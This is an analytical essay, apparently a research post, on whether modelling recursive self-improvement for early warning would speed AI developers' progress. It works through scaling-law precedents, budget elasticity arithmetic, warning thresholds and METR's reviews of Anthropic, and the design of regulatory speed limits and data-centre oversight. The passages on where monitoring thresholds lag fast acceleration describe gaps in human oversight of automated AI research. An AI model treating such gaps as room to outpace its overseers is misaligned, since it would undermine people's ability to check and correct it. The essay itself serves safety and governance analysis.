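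The ratio of 20 has otherwise held up well. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found it nearly optimal on a different dataset. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that this made no meaningful difference to the ratio.

This ratio isn't always the best one, though. Besiroglu and colleagues note that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that a lower ratio was best for higher-quality data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company with many users might do better to train a smaller model for longer, because a smaller model costs less to run.

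### What is public about reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Developers now rely on it heavily, but Cunningham and colleagues say its scaling laws are largely unpublished.

The most useful public study for a developer may be *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and several universities. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip), mostly to train models to solve maths problems. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the model's performance at 100,000.

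The curve separates the ceiling a training method approaches from how quickly it gets there. Doing one calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved, while several popular techniques mainly changed the speed. Developers can use these results as a list of things to improve, as Khatri and colleagues did when they combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL.

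Other public results show how limited such predictions still are. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) found laws for two game environments that held with up to a hundred times more compute, but it argues that no such laws exist for arbitrary environments. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that fitted curves predicted a language model's later performance better or worse depending on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. A developer with private records of many large runs could know much more.

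Developers see the commercial value of such knowledge. The blogger Simon Willison quotes a statement, apparently from Anthropic, about discovering "compute multipliers". A fourfold multiplier lets the company train the same model with 25 units of compute instead of 100. According to the statement, these multipliers are a competitive advantage that is hard to replicate, and Claude will eventually discover them by itself. A company that already searches this hard for efficiency has less to learn from a safety team's model.

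### How far the analogy carries

The two teams that developed scaling laws were trying to build better models. They asked how to divide a fixed budget, so developers could use the answer directly. A team that models RSI for early warning asks when progress will accelerate, and it may never calculate the best way to divide a budget. But its forecast would need many of the same elasticities, and a research manager who had them could do that calculation.

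The two cases differ more in their evidence than in their purpose. Hoffmann and colleagues could train hundreds of models, vary their size and data, and measure the loss of each one precisely. A company can't run hundreds of copies of its research department, so it has only one history to study, in which staff, chips, methods and AI tools all changed at once. Hoffmann and colleagues could also test their conclusion with a single large training run, whereas a company might have to wait many months to see whether a reorganisation had worked.

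Automation could shrink this difference, because a company can run many copies of an AI research team. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the training of NanoGPT more efficient, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest replacing human labour with AI labour in experiments with random budgets. As AI does more of the research, a study of research could more closely resemble a study of training, which would strengthen the analogy with scaling laws.

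### Research benchmarks as targets

Benchmarks of AI research ability may offer a second precedent. Evaluators build some of them as warnings. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Charles Foster of METR calls one benchmark "an early warning sign" because a big gap remains between passing it and doing real AI research.

A benchmark with automatic scoring could also be used for training, since reinforcement learning needs tasks and scores. Separate results for each skill would be especially useful for deciding what to improve. Cunningham and colleagues summarise company reports in which recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. A safety team might take the debugging results as a sign that full automation was still some way off, while a training team might use them to choose what to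 work on next.

There is little evidence that developers have trained models to do better on benchmarks built to give warning. Anthropic tracks the length of the software tasks its models can complete, a kind of measure that METR uses to assess risk. The figure rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. Anthropic's tracking shows that it finds the measure informative, but not that anyone trained a model to raise it. The figure would also rise if Anthropic made its models better at programming, which its customers pay for.

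Developers would probably want these skills anyway. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind built an AI coding agent to improve algorithms, including those used to train the models it runs on. A company with that goal would need tests of research ability even if no evaluator had published one. At most, the benchmarks may have saved developers some work, so they are a much weaker precedent than scaling laws.

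### Where the mechanism fails

A model's estimates can be too uncertain to support a ranking. In the two-process example, A1 and A2 differ by a factor of nine, so the company could be wrong about either one by a factor of eight and still choose correctly. If A1 were 1 and A2 were 1.3, overestimating A1 by a third would reverse the ranking.

The choice of equation also affects the ranking. If the two processes could partly replace each other, so that A was the square root of A1 × A2, doubling either would raise A by 41%. The ranking would then depend only on which took fewer resources to double. Whitfill and Wu's results are inconclusive on a similar question, whether researchers and compute can replace each other. The link from AI capabilities to algorithmic progress, which a developer would most like to strengthen, is also the one that METR considers most uncertain.

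A ranking can also change with scale. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that look better with little compute can do worse with a lot. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. A company that ranks its projects using small experiments could therefore put the wrong one first.

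The gains on a list also don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of improvements separately, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but all the improvements together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Compute multipliers may stack, as stated on Willison's blog, but a company that multiplied its separate estimates could greatly overestimate the combined gain.

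A proxy can also stop tracking progress once a company optimises for it. Cheng and colleagues found something like this when they trained models on maths problems. The trained models typically solved more problems than the original model on the first attempt, but often solved fewer when both had 1,024 attempts. A team that tracked only first attempts would miss this decline. It could matter for a system that searches for new research ideas, where an occasional success on a hard problem may be worth more than reliability on easy ones.

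Measures of a research department are even easier to distort. If managers try to reduce the time code waits for review, the quickest way is to review it less carefully. The model would then show a faster loop while errors accumulated in the next system.

Some bottlenecks are real but nobody can do much about them. Suppose an experiment takes one week to design, two to program, two to run and one to analyse. If AI made everything except the run ten times as fast, the experiment would take 2.4 weeks instead of six. Speeding up the other steps even more could not bring it below two. Trammell explains that some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let a company run more experiments at once without finishing any of them sooner. Shortening this sequence takes technical advances such as faster chips. The company might save some time by stopping failed runs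 early, but otherwise knowing that the run is the bottleneck would change little.

Trammell also describes a bottleneck that a company can work on, which is coordination between AI researchers. A million of them are useful only if they can avoid duplicating one another's work and can share and combine their results. Anthropic's agent teams are an early tool for this. The NanoGPT experiment could show how many agents can work together before they begin to get in each other's way, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools. Trammell proposes the experiment to find out whether an intelligence explosion is likely, but a developer could use the results to decide how many agents to run and which tools to build.

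Finally, a finding may apply to only one company. Chinchilla's ratio was useful to other developers because they were training similar networks on similar text. But how long code waits for review depends on a company's staff, software and rules, and a rival's longest delay may be at a different step. The company can still use such a finding to speed itself up, but a leaked or published model would help others less. They would learn more from its description of training methods than from its description of how the company organises its work.

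## How much faster AI progress would go because of the model

If a company's safety team finishes its model of recursive self-improvement and the research managers act on it, an AI system with some new capability might be ready in March instead of April. This gap is the counterfactual acceleration. Nobody has measured it for any developer, but simple arithmetic can show that it depends heavily on how badly the company was dividing its research budget before it had the model.

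### What a badly divided budget costs

In a perfectly divided budget, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, so even a flawless model would have nothing to correct.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a company falls short of this ideal, its budget still reflects what it believes about the value of each input. A model can therefore improve the budget only where those beliefs are wrong, and only if the modellers measure the elasticities independently of the budget. Companies publish too little for outsiders to do that, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that developers minimise costs and infer the elasticities from spending shares. A safety team could make the same assumption and still produce a forecast, but any budget would then look optimal, because the elasticities would have been calculated by assuming that it was.

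To see what wrong beliefs cost, assume that research effort is a product of three inputs:

research effort = (human researchers)^0.3 × (compute for experiments)^0.5 × (compute for running AI)^0.2

The exponents are the elasticities. These values are illustrative, although Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. Since the exponents add up to one, the best split of the budget is 30% for researchers, 50% for experiments and 20% for running AI.

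Call an input's elasticity a and its current share of spending s. If the company switches to the best budget without spending more overall, the amount of each input changes by a factor of a/s, which changes research effort by a factor of (a/s)^a. Taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum:

ln(research effort after ÷ research effort before) = sum of a × ln(a/s)

The table applies this formula to two imaginary companies that spend too little on running AI.

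| | Best budget | Company spending 10% on AI | Company spending 2% on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 30% | 40% | 45% |
| Compute for experiments | 50% | 50% | 53% |
| Compute for running AI | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Research effort gained by correcting the budget | – | 5% | 36% |

For the company that spends 10% on AI, the three terms of the sum are −0.086, 0 and 0.139. They add up to 0.052, or about 5% more research effort. For the company that spends 2%, the sum is 0.31, or about 36% more.

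Small mistakes in the budget barely slow progress. If every share were within a tenth of its best value, correcting the budget would speed up progress by at most about half a per cent. Spending half as much as it should on AI would slow the first company's progress by only 5%. A model would therefore speed up a company's progress a lot only if the company is badly wrong about something.

A manager might notice an error that large without a model. An extra dollar for running AI adds 2.7 times as much research as an extra dollar for salaries at the company that spends 10% on AI, and 15 times as much at the company that spends 2%. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One of them, a former research scientist at a leading AI company, suggested that $100,000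 of compute might be worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries. Taken literally, that is a tenfold gap, which the researcher described without needing elasticities, although it was a rough guess made to explain why companies might keep research-capable AI for themselves.

Errors inside a category are harder to see. The company that spends 10% on AI gives experiments the right total, but suppose it splits that compute 80/20 between two research areas that should get equal amounts. Correcting this would raise research effort by about 12%, more than twice the gain from correcting the three main shares. Under this formula, splitting a budget into finer categories can increase the measured loss but never reduce it. A detailed model can therefore help a research manager more than a toy model with the same three inputs, particularly at a company that spends most of its research compute on experiments.

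### From research effort to days

In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the return to research is 1, so 5% more research effort would eventually make algorithms 5% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. At that rate of progress, a 5% gain takes about 17 days, and the 36% gain takes about 103 days.

Feedback increases both figures. Each round of the loop adds the loop gain times what the previous round added, so the total multiplier is 1 + gain + gain² + …, or 1/(1 − gain). With the loop gain calculated earlier (0.585 before rounding), this is about 2.4, which raises the 17 days to 42 and the 103 days to 248.

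The multiplier grows without bound as the loop gain approaches one. It is 10 at a gain of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. At gains this high, a trivial correction to the budget could eventually bring progress forward by years, but the later rounds of feedback take a long time to arrive. The next table shows how much of the lead the company would have after one year, assuming that doubling research effort immediately doubles the flow of new improvements and that the elasticities stay constant.

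| Loop gain | Multiplier | 5% correction: days gained eventually | 5% correction: after one year | 36% correction: days gained eventually | 36% correction: after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17 | 12 | 103 | 72 |
| 0.585 | 2.4 | 42 | 16 | 248 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 87 | 18 | 515 | 115 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 174 | 19 | 1,029 | 123 |

The loop gain hardly affects the first year because 5% more research effort can at first make progress only about 5% faster, and 5% of a year is less than three weeks. Without feedback, this faster pace soon fades as the company uses up easy ideas, but a stronger loop makes it last longer. At a gain of one, it would last indefinitely, and the company would pull ahead by about 20 days every year. Above one, the lead would grow by more each year.

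Over the next year or two, the size of the budgeting error matters much more than the exact loop gain, because the very large figures in the table take many years to build up. At a loop gain of 0.9, the company would need more than six years to get half of the 174 days, and the elasticities are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

The gain would arrive more slowly than the table suggests. Managers need time to reassign people and chips, and a better training method doesn't strengthen the loop until the company has trained a new model with it.

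### What could make the true figure larger or smaller

These figures count days of algorithmic progress, but AI capabilities also depend on training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold growth, algorithms account for less than half of the progress towards a given capability, so it would arrive about 18 days sooner rather than 42, or 105 days sooner rather than 248. The gain could be even smaller if new algorithms only work well at a large scale. In an extreme case described by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms add nothing until the company has enough training compute to use them.

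On the other hand, the formula may understate how much a bad budget reduces research effort, because it lets a company make up for a shortage of one input fairly easily with more of another. If the inputs combined by the stricter rule from the example of two processes whose costs add, with the same best budget, one correction to the budget would raise research effort by about 13% instead of 5%, and the other by 167% instead of 36%. If the inputs could not replace each other at all, the first correction would double research effort and the second would raise it tenfold. Whitfill and Wu's results on researchers and compute are inconclusive, so much of this range remains possible.

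However, the shortages that slow research the most are also the easiest to notice. If research stopped whenever the AI agents ran out of compute, people would complain long before a modelling team finished its work. A developer is more likely to overlook a shortage that slows several projects than one that stops them.

The model could also be wrong. If it put the elasticity for running AI at 0.3 instead of 0.2, with 0.25 for researchers and 0.45 for experiments, the company that spends 10% on AI would gain 2.6% instead of 5% by using these estimates. The company that spends 2% would still gain 33% instead of 36%. A crude model is therefore good enough to correct a severe error, but fine adjustments need precise estimates that a developer may not be able to get.

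Finally, the formula covers only moving money between the company's existing activities. A detailed model could also lead managers to invent something, such as a tool for the slowest step or a way for AI to take over a task that people still do. In the example based on Jones's model, extending AI to another tenth of all tasks sped up progress by about 43%, more than either company gains by correcting its budget. But somebody would still have to work out how to automate those tasks, and the modellers could take credit only for identifying the right ones.

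### What developers already measure and act on

How much a company could gain also depends on what it already knows, and developers know a lot. Anthropic, for example, tracks how often Claude completes coding sessions without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, that rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

Anthropic also tests whether Claude can choose the next step in research. Its staff took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the human had the better idea. The best model beat the human 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic had chosen these moments because the human could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the human had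 made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. So there is already fairly detailed evidence about the step in which people still have an advantage.

Anthropic found at least one bottleneck just by running into it. As its engineers merged more code, human review began to hold up the work. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is merged, and Anthropic calculates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company expects finding and fixing bottlenecks to matter even more in future, and writes that this "may become the most important skill for any organization".

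OpenAI increased the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI 100-fold in six months. Since no share can exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Either OpenAI had been running far too little AI, or the right amount had risen steeply as its models improved. In both cases, nothing public suggests that OpenAI needed a detailed model of RSI to reallocate its compute this quickly.

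Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, notes that according to the model's documentation, it had not reached Google's warning thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research.

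Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded quite different a few weeks later. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the loop runs on its own.

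Both statements could be true. A lab can release models more often without improving them faster, and a lab that is running out of easy ideas may need AI's help just to keep its index rising at the old rate. The index is better evidence of acceleration than the interview, because Google tracked it over time, while the reported remarks include no figure for AI's contribution.

In August 2026, METR (2026) also found no appreciable overall acceleration in algorithmic optimisation in the public record. It called this somewhat of a puzzle, since AI companies had announced many efficiencies found with their own tools. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which suggests that the speed-up varies between developers or that improvements take time to become public.

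A company in Google's position might have the most to learn from a detailed model. The News International reports that AI writes over 75% of Google's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions. If most of the coding is automated and progress has not sped up, something else is holding it back, and a model that identified the cause could be valuable. Outsiders can't tell how much of this developers have already worked out. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, October 2026) uses the phrase "a rare look" to describe a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are working towards self-improving AI.

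### Would the company get there anyway?

Companies that measure this much and reallocate this quickly would probably correct a large error soon, even if their safety teams did no modelling. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

If a company would have corrected its budget anyway, the safety team's model would only bring the correction forward. Suppose the company spending 2% on AI would have fixed its budget six months later on its own. With a loop gain of 0.585, its lead from using the model would peak at about 57 days of algorithmic progress, instead of growing towards 248. The lead would then shrink, because without the model the company would have found the same easy improvements a little later. Another year and a half later, only about 25 days would be left. For the company spending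 10% on AI, the lead would peak at about nine days.

Ideas in AI also tend to occur to several people at once. Christiano (2023) gives the example of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Several people discovered it independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. A finding such as "review is too slow" probably depends even less on any one discoverer than chain of thought did.

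However, an error could last longer than six months, partly because few people know how to build this kind of model. Cunningham and eight colleagues, who wrote the paper together, work at many different organisations, but all nine are affiliated with the Elasticity Institute, which suggests that the field is small. By hiring one of these people, a safety team could give the company an analysis that its managers might otherwise have waited years for. This matters mostly for subtle errors, because a manager should discover a fifteenfold difference without an economist by asking each team, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, what it would do with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

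Internal politics could also keep a bad budget in place. In ten of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers described a trade-off between using scarce compute for internal research and using it to serve customers. A startup founder said the labs need to raise "another $20 billion every year", which forces them to show growing revenue. A research director who is right to ask for more research compute might be refused for years, but could win the argument with a credible estimate from a model.

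But a model helps little if something other than a lack of information is holding the company back. Executives who need revenue this quarter may accept every elasticity in the model and still use the chips to serve customers. Reallocating resources can also do harm that an elasticity doesn't capture. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, reports that Google moved Nobel laureate John Jumper to a team that was trying to catch up in coding, and that within months he had left for Anthropic and taken two colleagues with him.

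AI labour is also new, which I think is the best reason to expect large errors.

 

Managers have long experience of balancing researchers against chips, but only a year or two of balancing people against large numbers of AI agents, and the right balance changes with every model. Suppose a company starts the year with a perfect budget that spends 5% on running AI, and better models raise the best share to 20% by December. If the company doesn't change its budget, it will be forgoing about 15% more research effort by the end of the year. OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that the best share can move this fast and that developers follow it, perhaps with a delay of months.

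These points suggest that the model would speed up progress only slightly at a well-run developer. If the company would have corrected its error within six months anyway, a given capability would arrive at most about four days sooner in the 5% example and 24 days sooner in the 36% example, after allowing for growth in training compute. The model could save many months only by correcting a much larger error, perhaps one that is large because the inputs can't easily replace each other, or an error that the company would otherwise have left alone for years.

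### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

Slower progress later may also offset some of the acceleration. In a post supporting the evaluation team that later became METR, Christiano discussed whether to publish information on what language models and agents built from them can do. He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable.

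In 2023, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. He argues that if they were spending only millions on agents, cheap improvements would build up into an "overhang", and AI could improve suddenly once somebody invested more. Finding some of these improvements early leaves fewer for later, when progress might be more dangerous.

Christiano adds that this can't be true of every kind of progress. Speeding up everything by one day brings the future one day closer, so the days given back must average zero across all kinds of progress. He expects neglected areas to give back more than the average and heavily funded ones less. He thinks the number is well below zero for the quantity and quality of chips, meaning faster progress now leads to even faster progress later.

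Using AI to do AI research is no longer neglected, so the overhang argument is weaker for the field as a whole than it was in 2023. It may still apply to what a detailed model finds, because a company would use the model to direct money towards whatever it had overlooked. But halving the earlier estimates because of the overhang would count some of the same effect twice. The return to research already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and the 57-day lead already shrinks because the company would have made the same improvements later.

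Christiano also mentions the opposite view, that progress has momentum and acceleration now leads to more acceleration later. He thought both theory and the previous ten years of AI pointed against it. In the elasticity model, which view is right depends on the loop gain. A head start keeps growing if the loop gain is above one, but if it is below one, the head start fades once the company would have corrected its budget anyway. Christiano's view therefore fits the rough calibration of 0.585, but it would be wrong if AI progress became self-sustaining.

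The argument also depends on time being more valuable later. Christiano guessed that an extra day for technical safety research would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, because researchers could then study systems closer to the ones they worry about. He expected the value of a day for policy work to double several times. Losing one day in 2023 to gain half a day later could therefore be a fair trade or better. Some of those more valuable days have arrived by late 2026. A developer that speeds up now may be using up the time Christiano hoped to save, unless later days are worth much more than today's.

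Christiano made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration. This was largely because he thought such information mainly helps outsiders, since people who work with AI models every day already have a good intuitive sense of them. He also expected most of the acceleration to come from extra interest and investment, and little of it from better research decisions. A detailed model of a company's own research would go to insiders and could directly improve their decisions, so his ratio can't simply be applied to it.

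## What safety decisions the understanding serves, and how much detail they need

Yudkowsky's test is that information about an intelligence explosion has value only if it might change what somebody does. By this test, research can change an estimate and still have no value for a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would pause development if it thought a dangerous acceleration within a year was more than 20% likely. It currently puts the chance at 5%, and a long modelling project could only move that to somewhere between 3% and 8%. The project has no value for this decision, because the company would carry on whatever the project found. A crude measurement that might move the estimate to 30% could be very valuable, because it could lead the company to pause.

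A safety team that wants to justify a detailed model therefore has to name a decision that the model could change but a simpler measurement couldn't. The decisions below are the main candidates.

| Decision | What somebody needs to know | Detail needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company crossed its safety threshold? | How fast capabilities are improving compared with an earlier period, and whether AI is a likely cause | Overall rate |
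| Will the acceleration continue? | Whether the loop gain is rising, and how close it is to one | A few links of the loop |
| Is a sudden jump coming? | How much work waits for people, and how soon AI could do their part | Bottlenecks |
| How should a company or regulator slow progress? | How fast progress is, or how it responds to each input | Overall rate to limit results, bottlenecks to limit particular inputs |
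| What should governments require and prepare for? | How likely an explosion is, whether it has begun, and who is supervising the AI | Mixed |
| How should a company share effort between safety and capabilities? | How much AI speeds up each | Overall rate for each |

### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

According to Cotra, Anthropic's threshold is met when the company progresses at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, and automation is a plausible cause.

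Anthropic addressed the question in its August 2026 risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises the public version, in which Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

METR reviewed that part of the report with access to a private version and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thinks it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

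*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a 1.97-fold speed-up, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

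The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. METR could not narrow the range much further than 1.3 to 3 in its separate assessment of Anthropic's progress in October. A map of the company's bottlenecks would not show whether it was above or below 2. This hardly matters, because a company at 1.97 has almost exactly the same reason to take precautions as one at 2.03.

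The definition of the threshold matters more. The public statement compared Anthropic's research with the same research done without AI, while the threshold as Cotra describes it compares today's progress with an earlier period, so the two can give different answers. METR attributed to AI perhaps 80% of the doubling it estimated for October. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this share amounts to a 1.7-fold speed-up. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that AI had not doubled its pace and still meet both conditions of its threshold. The fix is clearer wording rather than a more detailed model.

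Judging whether AI is the cause takes extra evidence. Forethought recommends staff surveys and randomised trials in which some people work with AI and others without it. These trials can show how much AI helps without showing what still holds the company back.

Anthropic's previous risk report also needed better measurements more than it needed a more detailed model. METR reviewed the February 2026 report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of too few staff, with questions that were too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

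### Why an overall rate can come too late

An overall rate measures past progress, which is a problem if the pace is rising quickly. Forethought considers AI dangerous once it can make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23, and wants a warning at twice the 2020–23 pace. Under its main rule, a company would pause if it made three years' worth of progress in 18 months and AI was a plausible cause, unless strong protections were in place. If AI was very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months would be enough.

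The table shows how much warning each rule would give. The calculation is illustrative and assumes that the pace is steady until some date and then grows exponentially.

| How quickly the pace rises | Rule | Pace when the company meets the rule | Warning before the pace triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every two years | Three years' progress in 18 months | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| Doubles every two years | One year's progress in six months | 2.2 times | 11 months |
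| Doubles every six months | Three years' progress in 18 months | 4.6 times | None (almost 4 months late) |
| Doubles every six months | One year's progress in six months | 2.8 times | 3 weeks |

If the pace doubled every six months, even the quicker rule would give only three weeks to prepare. Forethought wants companies to measure their progress every two months, so they could easily miss that window.

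Forethought recognises that its rules would fail in a sudden acceleration, and proposes a test of what AI can do on its own. A company might choose ten AI research tasks and argue that if a model can't complete five of them, it won't speed up progress much. The test works only if a model that fails it is very unlikely to triple the pace of progress. To choose the tasks, somebody has to understand which ones hold back the rest.

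The best use for a detailed model is to warn of a jump in the rate of progress before it happens. The company in the earlier example has automated almost everything except high-level direction. If its safety team knew how much work was waiting for decisions about direction, it could give that warning before the overall rate changed.

The safety team would not need every detail that helps a research manager. In the earlier budgeting example, correcting how a company divided its experiment compute between two research areas gained more than correcting its three main spending shares. Knowing that split would help a safety team very little in predicting whether a jump is coming. A model built only for early warning could leave it out, and would then be less useful for speeding up research.

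### What three links can show

A model of the loop can be more detailed than an overall rate without mapping the full pipeline. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: more capable AI does more research labour, the added labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

Given METR's finding of doubled progress, Davidson thinks the first link now looks much stronger, because a moderate rise in capabilities brought a large increase in labour. The evidence on the second link is weaker. Extra labour has sped up progress without running into a shortage of compute for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still appear later. The third link may also be slightly stronger, because part of the acceleration came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement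 learning.

Davidson now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Someone who saw only the overall figure might have changed their view equally on both questions. In a later version of the post, Davidson adds that the speed-up could reflect better help with coding, better performance at research itself, or something else.

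The most important unknown is therefore how much progress extra labour can bring while compute stays fixed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) singles out the closely related question of whether useful experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody knows the answer. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from some very small experiments.

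How much AI progress would speed up depends on the return to research and on whether anything else holds research back. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for that return in three areas of AI. The calibration described earlier used about 1. If AI did all the research, the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. If compute for experiments held research back, that speed-up might never happen.

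A company could study this by varying the compute that similar teams receive. The result would help it divide its own budget, so the knowledge carries some risk. But the company would learn only one or two numbers, much less than a ranking of every delay in its research.

### Slowing down

According to Brinsa, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies in September 2026 to slow down because AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors. Making this an enforceable limit on speed would require someone to decide what to limit and how to measure it.

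As one option, Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period. A regulator would need a trusted capability score, a baseline and regular tests. The tests would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, since these can speed up research long before the public sees them. But the regulator would not need to know why progress was fast or where the bottlenecks were.

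Getting a reliable score in time is difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, an introduction to automated AI research, warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test protections.

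A speed limit that depended on a review as slow as METR's would be useless in a fast intelligence explosion. METR's review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered. In that time, Anthropic could have made more than seven months' worth of progress at the old pace if progress was twice as fast as before, and about three years' worth if it was ten times as fast.

Limiting inputs could be quicker to enforce, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capabilities. Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, including ways to pause particular workloads. The details of the research process matter a great deal for this kind of oversight.

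The table uses the earlier illustrative formula, in which human researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI have elasticities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. We assume that the company has divided its budget well and that halving research effort halves the pace of algorithmic progress. The table also shows the result if the inputs are harder to substitute, as in the rule where costs add.

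| Limit on one input | Inputs easy to substitute | Inputs harder to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of halving compute for running AI | 13% slower | 17% slower |
| Cut in compute for running AI needed to halve the pace | 97% | 83% |
| Cut in compute for experiments needed to halve the pace | 75% | 67% |

In this example, halving the compute for AI researchers would hardly slow the company, though a regulator might expect it to halve the pace. The company could also recover some of the loss by moving money to other inputs.

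A cruder way to slow research needs no such knowledge. Halving all three inputs would halve research effort under either formula, and stopping all research every other month would do roughly the same. Detailed knowledge makes it possible to slow progress with less disruption, perhaps while leaving safety research alone. This is valuable because a less disruptive slowdown is easier to agree to, but a government can pause AI research without detailed knowledge.

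Forethought proposes a different kind of speed limit, which a company would set for itself by working out how fast it can safely improve its AI with its current processes. As progress speeds up, the company may have to run tests more often and get outside approval for important decisions more quickly. Employees may also have too little time to report that the company is breaking its rules. To set this limit, the company needs to know its safety process in detail. If testing and outside review take four months, for example, a company that trains a new generation every three months will always be building on a model that nobody has finished checking.

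Forethought would let a company exceed its limit to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". That exception could make the limit meaningless, since every company can claim that its rivals are less cautious. To test such a claim, someone would need comparable information about the speed and precautions of at least two companies.

### What governments want to know

Governments could require companies to report information that outsiders can't collect. Chan and colleagues want this because companies use their newest systems internally first, so much of AI research could become automated without anyone outside noticing. They say current reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies should measure.

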